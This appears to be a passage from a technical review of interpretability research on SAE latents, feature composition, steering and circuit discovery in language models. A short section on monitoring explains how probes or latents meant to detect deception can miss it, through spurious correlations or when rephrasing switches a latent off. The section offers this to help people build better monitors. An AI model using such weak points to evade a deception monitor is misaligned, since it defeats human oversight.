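A change at an early layer passes through more nonlinear computation before it reaches the output, so the latents have more opportunities to interact. To see how much the increase in additivity with depth depends on the latents themselves, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same space. The mixtures' effects also became more additive with depth in eight of nine comparisons, so part of the increase comes from the layers that follow.

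The mixtures were less additive than the latents in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour at the main layers. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the additive model missed 12% with mixtures and 2% with latents, though the two figures were almost equal when the same model compared numbers. This is evidence for the component account, because SAE latents are better units for predicting joint effects than arbitrary axes through the same space. However, random mixtures are an easy baseline to beat. A comparison with the latents' own parts, such as the meta-latents for "Einstein", would better test whether a latent is the right unit.

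### From "shovel" to "yellow shovel"

The researchers decided which latents stayed active in these experiments, but in ordinary text, adding a word can change which latents are active. If latents work like items on a list, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow".

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026) first checked whether an SAE can behave this way when the true features are known. They made artificial activation vectors by adding up known directions, each present 20% of the time, and trained ReLU SAEs on them. They then recorded which latents were active for each of two features alone and for both together. Ideally, the set for both would be the union of the two single-feature sets. With up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, the overlap between the actual set and this union was usually between 80% and 100%. Narrow SAEs did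 worse, mostly because some expected latents turned off.

This shows that SAEs can combine sets of latents as expected, but not that they have found the features. An SAE whose latents were all active on every input would get a perfect score. In the largest version of the test, the researchers used 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, so a training vector contained about 1,000 of them. That is far too many for a sparse method to separate, but SAEs that were wide enough still scored well.

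Bolik and colleagues then gave real models sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives before the noun, and compared which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents turned off, and more turned off as they added adjectives. The pattern was similar across several kinds of SAE and models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. TopK SAEs can't pass this test regardless of the model, because a new latent can become active only if another turns off.

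Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers of Gemma 3 270M and found that up to about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in the earlier ones. At the layer where these latents disappeared, most had inputs close to zero on the noun. They had faded, with little sign that the adjective was actively suppressing them.

Absorption could explain some of the losses, if a latent for "yellow shovel" activates instead of the one for "shovel". But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping directions is enough to explain the pattern.

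Some of the lost latents may be ones that should turn off. A noun's activation vector contains information about the words before it, so a latent for "a word directly after *a*" should turn off when an adjective comes between *a* and the noun. The count also gives a barely active latent the same weight as a strong one. A useful control would insert a word that doesn't describe the noun, and measure how much of the lost activation strength affects the model's predictions. For now, the result rules out treating the set of active latents as a simple list of an object's properties, but it doesn't show that the model stores "shovel" differently when the shovel is yellow.

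### Decoders with interaction terms

An ordinary SAE can only add up its latents' directions. If the activation vector contains something extra whenever two features occur together, the SAE needs a separate latent for that combination or it will leave an error. Another possibility is to give the decoder a direction for each pair:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + Σ *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ

The last sum runs over all pairs of latents, and a pair contributes only when both are active. With 50,000 latents, there are about 1.25 billion pairs, so learning a separate *d*ᵢⱼ for each is impractical.

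*PolySAE* (2026) avoids this by projecting the latents' activations into a much smaller space and forming the products there. All terms share this projection, so an interaction always involves the features that the linear part uses. The encoder stays linear before its sparsity rule, and higher-order terms get less capacity than lower-order ones. This keeps the list of latents readable and moves their combinations into the decoder. It could reduce the need for composite latents such as "red triangle", but a sparsity penalty on the encoder would still favour activating one latent rather than two.

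Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks store "feature identity", meaning which concepts are present, together with "feature integration", meaning how they combine. The model starts from an SAE with 50,000 latents on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second component predicts what the SAE fails to reconstruct, using a linear term and a term for pairs. Each latent has a learned vector *v*ᵢ of 300 numbers, and the pair term is based on

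½[(Σ *v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ)² − Σ (*v*ᵢ*f*ᵢ)²] = Σ *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ

with the squares and products taken separately for each of the 300 numbers, and the last sum over all pairs. For two latents with *vf* equal to 2 and 3, this gives ½(25 − 13) = 6, which is 2 × 3. Claflin's printed formula applies the half only to the first square, which would give −0.5, so this is probably a misprint of the standard form.

Claflin trained the second component in two ways, either after the SAE or jointly with it. The table gives the reductions in reconstruction error and in how much the reconstruction distorts the model's predictions:

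| | Trained after the SAE | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, both terms | 23.4% | 41.3% |
| Distortion of predictions, linear term only | 29.8% | 50.9% |
| Distortion of predictions, pair term only | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Distortion of predictions, both terms | 29.8% | 51.9% |

These gains are large, but most of them aren't evidence of interaction. In the sequential version, the linear term made up 95.5% of the correction's size. A linear term that uses the same activations as the decoder only changes each latent's direction from *d*ᵢ to *d*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ, which an ordinary SAE could have learned. The sequential baseline was also weak, because Claflin kept only the 250 most active latents of an SAE trained to use 1,024. The joint version had a different baseline, so the increase from 23.4% to 41.3% doesn't measure only the benefit of joint training.

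In the joint version, the pair term used alone reduces the distortion by 8.6%, but adding it to the linear term improves the result by only one percentage point. Claflin stresses that the pair term uses just 3% of the parameters, but also notes that the linear term already provides most of the pair term's gains.

Claflin tested for interaction directly, using texts that were either formal or casual and either emotional or neutral. He trained a second SAE on the layer that combines the pairs and set one of its 7,500 latents to different values. The effects on the logits of four groups of words showed an interaction between formality and emotion (*p* = 0.027). Claflin had chosen this latent because it responded strongly to the different kinds of text, so a new experiment would need to confirm the result. Such latents could not be usefully described from the texts that activated them most, because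 those texts mainly contained words like "that" or closing brackets.

### New combinations of familiar features

Even an accurate pair term may be useless for a pair that never occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove this for kernel models, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs. Their theorem applies when the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For two components, the model's output on a training example is

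*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(first component) + *f*₂(second component) + *f*₁₂(both)

The last term lets the model fit any training data. For a new pair, training gives this term no value, so the prediction is just *f*₁ + *f*₂. A model trained on "pink" and "elephant" separately can therefore predict an additive effect of "pink elephant", but not an interaction between the two words.

This means such a model can't do some tasks. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, it can't infer that A is equivalent to C, because adding one value for each item can't determine whether two items match. The model can also fail on additive tasks. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a "memorization leak", in which part of the model's answer depends on the particular combinations it saw in training and is missing for new ones. In "shortcut bias", the model relies on a component that happened to accompany the right answer in training.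 They found that the theory also described the behaviour of convolutional networks and vision transformers on similar tasks.

The pair terms that Ma and colleagues fitted don't contradict this, because they predicted the effects of new subsets of the same 16 latents, and each pair had appeared together in about a quarter of the fitting data. Decoders like Claflin's could do better than a table of pairs, since *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ has a value even when latents *i* and *j* never occurred together, but no one has tested whether that value is right for an unseen pair.

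In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied new combinations of features whose true effects added up exactly. They generated up to 10,000 features, each with its own direction, and summed them in a space with fewer dimensions than features. The task was to decide whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. In training, that feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test, only with features from the second half.

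If one feature usually occurs with another, a linear probe for the first can learn to use the second feature's direction as evidence, which fails when the second feature is absent. Even a probe that avoids this shortcut has trouble when the first feature occurs with different features, because when there are more features than dimensions, those features interfere with the probe differently. Ignoring constants, recovering a million features with 100 active at once takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with linear readouts, while many language models have a few thousand.

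An SAE's encoder is partly nonlinear, but it makes only one pass, with fixed weights learned from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead solved for the sparse code separately on each input, using an algorithm called FISTA. It starts with every feature's strength at zero, then repeatedly measures the reconstruction error, adjusts all the strengths to reduce it, and shrinks them towards zero. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine of 0.5 and only the first feature is present, at strength 1. Projecting onto the second direction gives 0.5, but the solver can set the second feature's strength to zero because the first already accounts for the whole vector.

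They combined the solver with different dictionaries to find the source of the failure:

| Directions | Strengths | Results on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | Solved for each input | About 97% accuracy at every size tested |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | No consistent advantage over a linear probe |
| Learned by an SAE | Solved for each input | No meaningful improvement over the encoder |
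| Learned with the solver | Solved for each input | 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the probe, but worse than the probe with many more |

The method in the last row alternates between solving for the strengths and adjusting the directions. With 100 features, it needed only about 1,000 training examples to recover them almost perfectly, while more data didn't close the gap for SAEs. With 5,000 features, this method also failed, and its directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

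Even when given the true directions, a solver can't recover the active features in every code. In the circle of five directions, two features that aren't neighbours add up to 0.62 times the direction of the feature between them. Any method that looks for the sparsest explanation will choose that single feature instead of the two that are active. The 97% result required enough dimensions for the number of active features.

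### Dictionary, encoder or linear hypothesis

In the synthetic tests, the main fault is in the SAE's dictionary. Better inference barely helped with the SAE's directions but nearly solved the problem with the true ones. The encoder is a secondary problem, since even a perfect dictionary would need a good way to find the features' strengths. The linear representation hypothesis can't be at fault in these tests, because the researchers built the data to satisfy it.

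Nobody can repeat the decisive comparison on language models, because they have no known dictionary to substitute. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-2B for eight text datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8% with their learned dictionary and solver, 95.6% with the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. Results for the small Pythia-70M were even closer. The method is practical on real activations, but no combinations of concepts were held out from training, so these results don't show how well it works on new combinations.

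A natural next test is to solve separately on each yellow-shovel sentence with a better dictionary. If the latents for "shovel" stayed active, the instability would come from SAEs. If they still disappeared, the model would more likely be changing its representation of a noun when an adjective comes before it. A fixed direction for "shovel" would then be an incomplete description with any encoder.

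Garg and colleagues separated the claim that activation vectors are sums of feature directions from the claim that features can be read out linearly. People often add a third claim, that features' effects on behaviour add up. Claflin's small pair term gives little reason to doubt the first claim, at least for the layer in question. Linear readout can fail under superposition even when the sum is exact, and additive effects are only an approximation, good for some late layers and poor for many early ones. Someone who accepts only the first claim can keep a list of features, but needs a nonlinear way to read them and a model of how later layers combine them.

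### Steering with several features at once

Steering usually adds directions, whereas the experiments above removed latents that were already active. Ma and colleagues also tested one case of steering, using 16 published directions meant to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for 1,024 combinations of these directions. An additive model left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and its rank correlation with the actual results was 0.59. Adding terms for pairs of directions improved these figures to 39% and 0.78.

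Additivity was much worse here than in the removal experiments, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Accuracy measures how often the right option has the highest logit. Suppose the right option's logit must rise by 4 to become the highest, and two directions raise it by 2 and 3. Neither changes the answer alone, but both together do, even though their effects on the logit add up exactly. The directions are also added at 16 different layers, so an earlier one can change how the model responds to a later one.

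Adding pair terms made the predictions of accuracy worse in five of the 14 subjects. The terms reduced the missed variation from 92% to 57% in chemistry but raised it from 77% to 93% in law. A model with 120 pair terms can overfit, so it needs testing on combinations that weren't used to fit it.

Someone steering with several features can reasonably use their separate effects to choose candidates, but still needs to test the final combination. Using fewer directions should make the combined effect more predictable. In a smaller run of the steering experiment, the variation that the additive model missed rose from 26% with six directions to 79% with 20. Smaller changes may help too, since halving the contributions that Ma and colleagues removed made effects more additive in eight of nine cases. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing an SAE. Across six SAEs for the same layer, it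 was almost unrelated to how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong.

### Monitoring for new combinations

A probe that monitors a model for one feature may also respond to other features that often appear with it. If every deceptive example in the training data concerns money, a probe for deception may partly detect talk about money. It will seem accurate on similar examples but could miss deception about computer code. The test set should therefore contain combinations of features that never appeared in training, and the training data should show the target feature in as many contexts as possible.

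On current evidence, replacing the probe with SAE latents doesn't solve this problem. A monitor that relies on one latent can also miss its subject, because a few extra words can turn that latent off while the subject stays the same. Testing the monitor on rephrased and expanded versions of the same text would reveal this weakness. The limits on linear readouts apply to recovering all of a model's features at once, so a probe for one important feature may still work well, but its results on familiar combinations aren't enough to tell whether it does.

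## Circuits built from the same parts

The last of the four kinds of arrangement is wiring. If two behaviours use the same heads and MLPs connected in different ways, listing the parts won't distinguish them, and deleting a part to remove one behaviour will damage the other.

### How researchers find a circuit

The usual method starts with two prompts that differ only in the information of interest. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) gives the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb, and "The key on the cabinet", which needs a singular one. In activation patching, researchers run the model on the second prompt and save the output of every head and MLP. They then run it on the first prompt, but replace one part's output with the saved one. If the model's preference for a plural verb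 falls, that part carries information about the number of keys. Hanna and colleagues prefer this to setting outputs to zero, because a part may almost never output zero, and the unusual value could itself harm the model's performance.

To patch an edge, researchers replace only what one part receives from another. Testing every edge separately would take too long in a large model, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

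effect of edge *u* → *v* ≈ (*z*ᵤ′ − *z*ᵤ) · *g*ᵥ

Here *z*ᵤ and *z*ᵤ′ are the outputs of *u* on the first and second prompts. The gradient *g*ᵥ measures how quickly the preference changes when the input to *v* changes slightly. The method needs two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the preference has reached a ceiling. Suppose the preference equals *z* up to a maximum of 1, and *z* is 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Patching lowers the preference from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But at *z* = 2 a slight change in *z* doesn't affect the preference, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points, at *z* = 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the gradients are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, so the estimate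 becomes −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, much closer to the true effect.

Researchers then keep the edges with the largest estimated effects, whether they help or hurt the right answer, and test the resulting circuit. They run the model on the first prompt while everything outside the circuit behaves as it did on the second. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original preference that remains, on a scale where 0 is the preference on the second prompt and 1 is the intact model's preference. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

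### Four nodes, two circuits

Suppose a model reads the words "Ann Bob Ann Cy". It has two early heads, P and Q, and two later heads, R and S. P marks the word that occurs twice, and Q marks the latest word. If a word's mark reaches R, R raises that word's score, and if it reaches S, S lowers the score.

| | Edges in use | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit 1 | P → R, Q → S | Raises "Ann", lowers "Cy" |
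| Circuit 2 | P → S, Q → R | Raises "Cy", lowers "Ann" |

The two circuits share every node but have opposite effects. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Here the index is 4/4 = 1 for nodes and 0/4 = 0 for edges. If we also count the edges from the input to P and Q and from R and S to the output, the edge index rises to 4/8 = 0.5.

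Deleting R disables part of both circuits, but cutting P → R affects only circuit 1. Intervening on edges can therefore separate behaviours that intervening on nodes can't.

Since a transformer's parts all share the residual stream, whether a connection is in use depends on what the earlier part writes and what the later part reads. For an attention head, researchers can describe this more exactly by splitting the matrix that compares tokens into channels. The head's score for looking from token *d* to token *s* is

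σ₁(*x*_d · *u*₁)(*v*₁ · *x*_s) + σ₂(*x*_d · *u*₂)(*v*₂ · *x*_s) + …

where *x*_d and *x*_s are the two tokens' activation vectors. The directions *u* and *v* are the matrix's singular vectors, and each σ gives the strength of one channel. The first channel adds to the score when *d* contains *u*₁ and *s* contains *v*₁. A third circuit could therefore have the same edges as circuit 1 but use a different channel on each, for instance to pass on whether a word is a name. Its overlap with circuit 1 would be 1 for nodes, 1 for edges and 0 for pairs of an edge and a channel.

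In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) compare circuits at all three levels. They count 156 nodes, 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 possible pairs of an edge and a channel in GPT-2 Small.

### Early evidence of reuse

Researchers first noticed shared parts in circuits for similar tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for this task also appeared in its circuit for naming the colour of an object in a list.

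Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for a shared procedure in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts contained numerals, number words or months, for example in a list of people born in February, March and April, and the model had to give the next item. They removed heads and MLPs one at a time, keeping those whose removal reduced performance too much, until they could remove no more. The three circuits had several heads in common. The table gives the drop in performance when they removed each of three such heads:

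| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Attention heads are labelled by layer number, then head number. Head 4.4 seems to detect neighbouring members of a sequence. In prompts with months in order and numerals out of order, it connected the months but not the numerals. Head 7.11 carries the result to the last token, head 9.1 picks out the latest member, and MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next one. On this account, the same parts treat different kinds of items in the same way.

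*Break It Down* looked for the reverse, separate subroutines inside one network. In it, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image models to pick the odd one out of four pictures, where the other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. They then froze each model and learned which weights to keep so that the remaining weights could judge "inside" but ignore "touching". Selecting weights is itself a form of training and might assemble a subroutine that the model never used, so they also deleted the selected weights from the full model. If the subroutine was separate, the model should get worse at judging "inside" but still judge "touching" well.

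Many of the vision and language models tested had subnetworks like this, though most did not separate the subroutines perfectly. This gives some support for identifying circuits by their wiring, because a mask over weights can divide one neuron's connections between two subnetworks.

### The same circuit for every task

Two tasks may share a part because they use the same procedure or because every task needs that part. The studies of similar tasks couldn't distinguish these explanations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish them using less closely related tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, finding an object's colour in a passage, and easy and hard science questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

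They scored every node on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consists of the nodes kept for at least half the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the backward pass assigns importance to nodes.

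They measured three things:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity compares the accuracy lost when they zero the task's circuit with the accuracy lost when they zero a random set of nodes of the same size and types. It gives the extra loss as a fraction of normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they zero its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they zero another task's circuit.

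| | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs recur across examples of a task, but zeroing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as zeroing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. Zeroing may disrupt a model for the reason Hanna and colleagues give, so Li and Subramani repeated the tests, replacing each part's output with its average instead of zero. The gaps between the damage from a task's own circuit and the damage from another task's were 1.6 and 6.9 points for circuits of heads and MLPs, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neuron circuits, so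 the difference in specificity doesn't depend on zeroing.

This result depends on the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of them and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% is about 24 nodes. EAP-IG selected an average of 20 to 24 MLP blocks among those nodes, depending on the task. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, so their overlap is at least 0.69 whatever the tasks are. Removing that many MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on almost any task. The Llama and Qwen models have more heads, and their circuits overlapped less. But those circuits also contained most of the models' MLP blocks, and the gaps were just as small.

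Li and Subramani found that all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 nodes, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, and the other two attended to the tokens relevant to the current task.

They also zeroed only the nodes that were in one task's circuit but not another's, using a stricter definition that counted a node only if it appeared in every example's circuit. For most tasks, this reduced accuracy on the other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception. When its exclusive nodes were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%, so some heads and MLPs specialise.

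### Why neuron circuits vary

Neurons may have low reuse because they represent the items in a prompt, and the items change. Li and Subramani found good evidence for this when they repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B with SAE latents as nodes. The latents behaved much like neurons. Their mean reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons, and their specificity was almost the same, although their circuits had only about a tenth as many nodes.

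On the IOI task, 256 latents recurred in at least half the examples. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

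This result is a problem for describing a circuit as a list of components. A model could process a prompt about Mary and one about Kelly through the same steps but with different latents, as the sequence circuit seems to do with numerals and months. A list of latents would then show which items were involved but not the procedure they share. Listing whole heads instead might capture the procedure, but also include components that every other task needs.

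### Does wiring separate the tasks?

Li and Subramani define a circuit by its nodes and include all the model's edges between them. By this definition, circuits 1 and 2 in the four-node example are the same circuit. The small specificity gaps therefore show that lists of heads and MLPs don't distinguish the tasks, but not whether the connections between these components would.

Hanna and colleagues compared the edges of circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were formal, such as subject-verb agreement, and five were functional, such as recalling capital cities. The median edge overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.11, whereas Li and Subramani, using EAP-IG, found an average node overlap of 0.56.

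We can't attribute the whole difference to wiring, because the tasks, the models and the rules for choosing a circuit's size also differ, and overlap usually falls when the units get smaller. Suppose two circuits have ten nodes each, share eight of them, and include every possible edge between their own nodes. Their node overlap is 8/12 = 0.67. Each has 45 edges, of which they share 28, so their edge overlap is 28/62 = 0.45, which is lower than their node overlap even though the nodes completely determine the edges.

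An overlap of 0.11 is also large given the circuits' sizes. The agreement circuits contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the circuits for naming an object's colour contained 3%. Random circuits of those sizes would overlap by about 0.006, and the most they could overlap is 0.24, if the larger contained all of the smaller.

A direct test would leave every node in place, cut the edges that only one task's circuit uses, and check whether performance drops most on that task. Neither study did this, but Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks with the rest of the model corrupted. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true of circuits for functional tasks. Yet the median edge overlap was only 0.15 between two formal circuits, compared with 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. So circuits with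 mostly different edges can still do related work.

### One circuit for each prompt

The studies above combine many prompts into one circuit per task, which could hide differences between prompts. Franco and colleagues instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt using ACC++, a method that needs one run of the model and no altered prompt.

The method starts from the parts that directly affect the answer's score. For a head that attends from one token to another, it splits the tokens' activation vectors into what each earlier part contributed, then splits each contribution by channel. It ranks these pieces by their effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become the edges into that head, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output, so some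 connections are missing.

Franco and colleagues' main test used 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two orders of names. The recipient is named first in prompts like "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and second in prompts like "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They traced the prompts that each model answered correctly, measured the Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) between every two circuits, and grouped similar circuits into families.

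When they compared edges and channels together, GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly into two families by name order, while Pythia-160M's grouped mainly by wording. Gemma-2 2B's followed neither pattern clearly. The groups were least distinct with nodes alone, clearer with edges, and clearest with channels included. This judgment comes from plots of the distances rather than a score, but it is the most direct evidence here that wiring contains information missing from a list of nodes.

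To find out how the two GPT-2 families differed, Franco and colleagues compared the signals reaching each head in the most typical circuit from each family. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits, but head 9.9, which copies the right name to the output, received very different ones. In the prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attended to Kelly. Justin comes first in his sentence, so this signal can't identify him, and the circuit for that prompt relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

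The same head therefore does the same job with different inputs. Different heads also received similar inputs, as head 3.2 in one family received nearly the same signal as head 4.7 in the other. Comparing circuits by their edges counts this as a difference, although the two heads may be doing the same thing.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the families. A language model wrote them from the texts where each signal was strongest. For the "second item" signal, those texts were mostly computer code and mathematics, with pairs such as *x* and *y*, so applying the description to Jack and Kelly takes some extrapolation. Another language model checked the descriptions for a larger set of signals. It accepted them significantly more often for strongly activating texts than for random ones in 63% of cases for GPT-2 Small, but only 31% for Gemma-2 2B.

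Differences in wiring can also come from the words in the prompt. In Pythia, the circuit for "commuting to the station" included a head that was missing from the circuit for "working at the store", apparently because the first sentence has a second "to". The same concern applies to a test of a multilingual model, mGPT, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used mostly the same heads and MLPs in all four languages, but its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language when the comparison included channels. Pairs of languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits (a correlation of 0.83), but there were only six pairs, and related languages also have more similar words.

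### More than one circuit for a behaviour

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that many circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit can have many interpretations. The comparisons so far have assumed that each behaviour has one circuit, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that this is a problem in practice. Circuits of heads and MLPs found with EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. This doesn't show that both methods' circuits are right, but a researcher who used only one method would not have known that there was another candidate.

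Backup connections can make several circuits equally good. Suppose P and Q can each send a signal of 1 to R, and R outputs their sum, up to a maximum of 1. The circuit with only P → R gives the full output, and so does the one with only Q → R. Cutting either edge alone in the intact model doesn't change R's output, so testing one edge at a time would suggest that neither matters.

More detail makes this ambiguity worse. If each edge also has two channels, either of which can carry the full signal, there are four minimal circuits instead of two. ACC++ avoids some choices, such as which altered prompt to use, but introduces others. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, and removing pieces in order of rank finds one set that is enough to redirect the head's attention, but other sets might also be enough.

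Comparing wiring can distinguish two behaviours that use the same nodes, as with name order in GPT-2. But it also makes the circuit for a single behaviour harder to identify, because the same set of nodes can have many candidate sets of edges and channels.

Testing combinations of cuts can reduce the number of candidate circuits. In the example with P and Q, cutting both edges stops the output, which shows that each edge was a backup for the other. A circuit that includes both edges and the rule for combining them predicts the result of every cut, while the two smaller circuits each predict only some of the results. The larger circuit is the better description in this case, but a search for the smallest faithful circuit would miss it.

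### Editing a single behaviour

Deleting the heads and MLPs in a circuit is a poor way to remove one behaviour, because the same nodes also serve unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that editing whole weight matrices to change a fact could have side effects for the same reason. They think such side effects are less of a concern for interventions on directions in activation space.

Neurons and latents allow more selective edits, but the side effects are still considerable. In Gemma-2-2B, the colour task and the science questions lost 55% to 72% of their accuracy when their own neurons or latents were removed, and 26% to 31% when those of another task were removed. The low reuse is also a problem, because an edit to the neurons that recur across examples could leave the behaviour intact, as it did for IOI.

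Editing an edge or channel could be more precise. Franco and colleagues found that removing some of the signals in their IOI circuits changed the model's performance much more than removing random ones, while barely altering the activation vectors. This shows that small edits can work, but it does not establish that they are selective, because the study did not report their effect on unrelated tasks.

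Even a selective edit may work only for some versions of a prompt. If GPT-2 uses the "second item" signal only when the recipient's name comes second, blocking it should cause errors on those sentences and few on the others. That would be a good test of the explanation, but anyone trying to remove the behaviour would also have to find the route used for the other sentences. Backup connections could provide yet another route that becomes active only after the edit. So the edited model needs testing on reordered and reworded prompts to see whether the behaviour is gone, and on tasks that share the same nodes to see what else has changed.

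## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

The nodes of a circuit have so far been heads, MLPs, neurons or SAE latents. The architecture fixes the first three, and researchers derive latents from activations, so any of them may not match the steps of the computation that the weights carry out. In parameter decomposition, researchers look for those steps in the weights by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few on any one input. Each piece reads one direction and writes another. The pieces could therefore provide the definition of the reading circuits that Bushnaq's criterion for a feature lacked.

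### One matrix, several splits

A column of numbers times a row of numbers gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind. Any weight matrix is a sum of such matrices:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

The ᵀ turns a column into a row. Each term is a parameter subcomponent. Given an input *x*, it reads the number *v* · *x* and writes that multiple of *u*. For example:

[[1, 1], [0, 1]] = (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

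On the input (3, 0), the first subcomponent reads 3 and writes (3, 0). The second reads 0 and writes nothing, so removing it leaves the output unchanged. But the same matrix has other splits, such as (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ:

| Input | Output | First split needs | Second split needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | One subcomponent | One subcomponent |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2) | One subcomponent | Both |
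| (2, −2) | (0, −2) | Both | One subcomponent |

The first split would be better if the network's inputs were all multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the second if they were all multiples of (1, 0) or (1, −1), because no input would then need more than one subcomponent. The matrix alone doesn't determine which split is better. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, uses only the matrix, and all three inputs in the table would need both of its pieces.

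Sometimes knowing which inputs use each subcomponent doesn't determine how to split the matrix either. If nearly every input needs both subcomponents, any split is as good as any other, and the whole matrix is the sensible unit.

### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors with the same number of entries. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each vector mattered, kept the *k* most important, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. A penalty also favoured vectors whose weight matrices had low rank.

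Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list three problems with this. Each vector takes as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on *k*, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradients can be a very poor measure of importance, as they are when an output has reached a ceiling. Their version, SPD, uses rank-one pieces of single matrices and replaces *k* with a learned estimate of which pieces are needed for each input.

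The tests of SPD used toy networks with known mechanisms, including Elhage and colleagues' network that stores five features in two dimensions. The matrix that writes the features has rank two, so two subcomponents could add up to it. SPD found five, one for each feature's direction, and left its other 15 subcomponents close to zero. With five, an input that contains one feature needs only one subcomponent.

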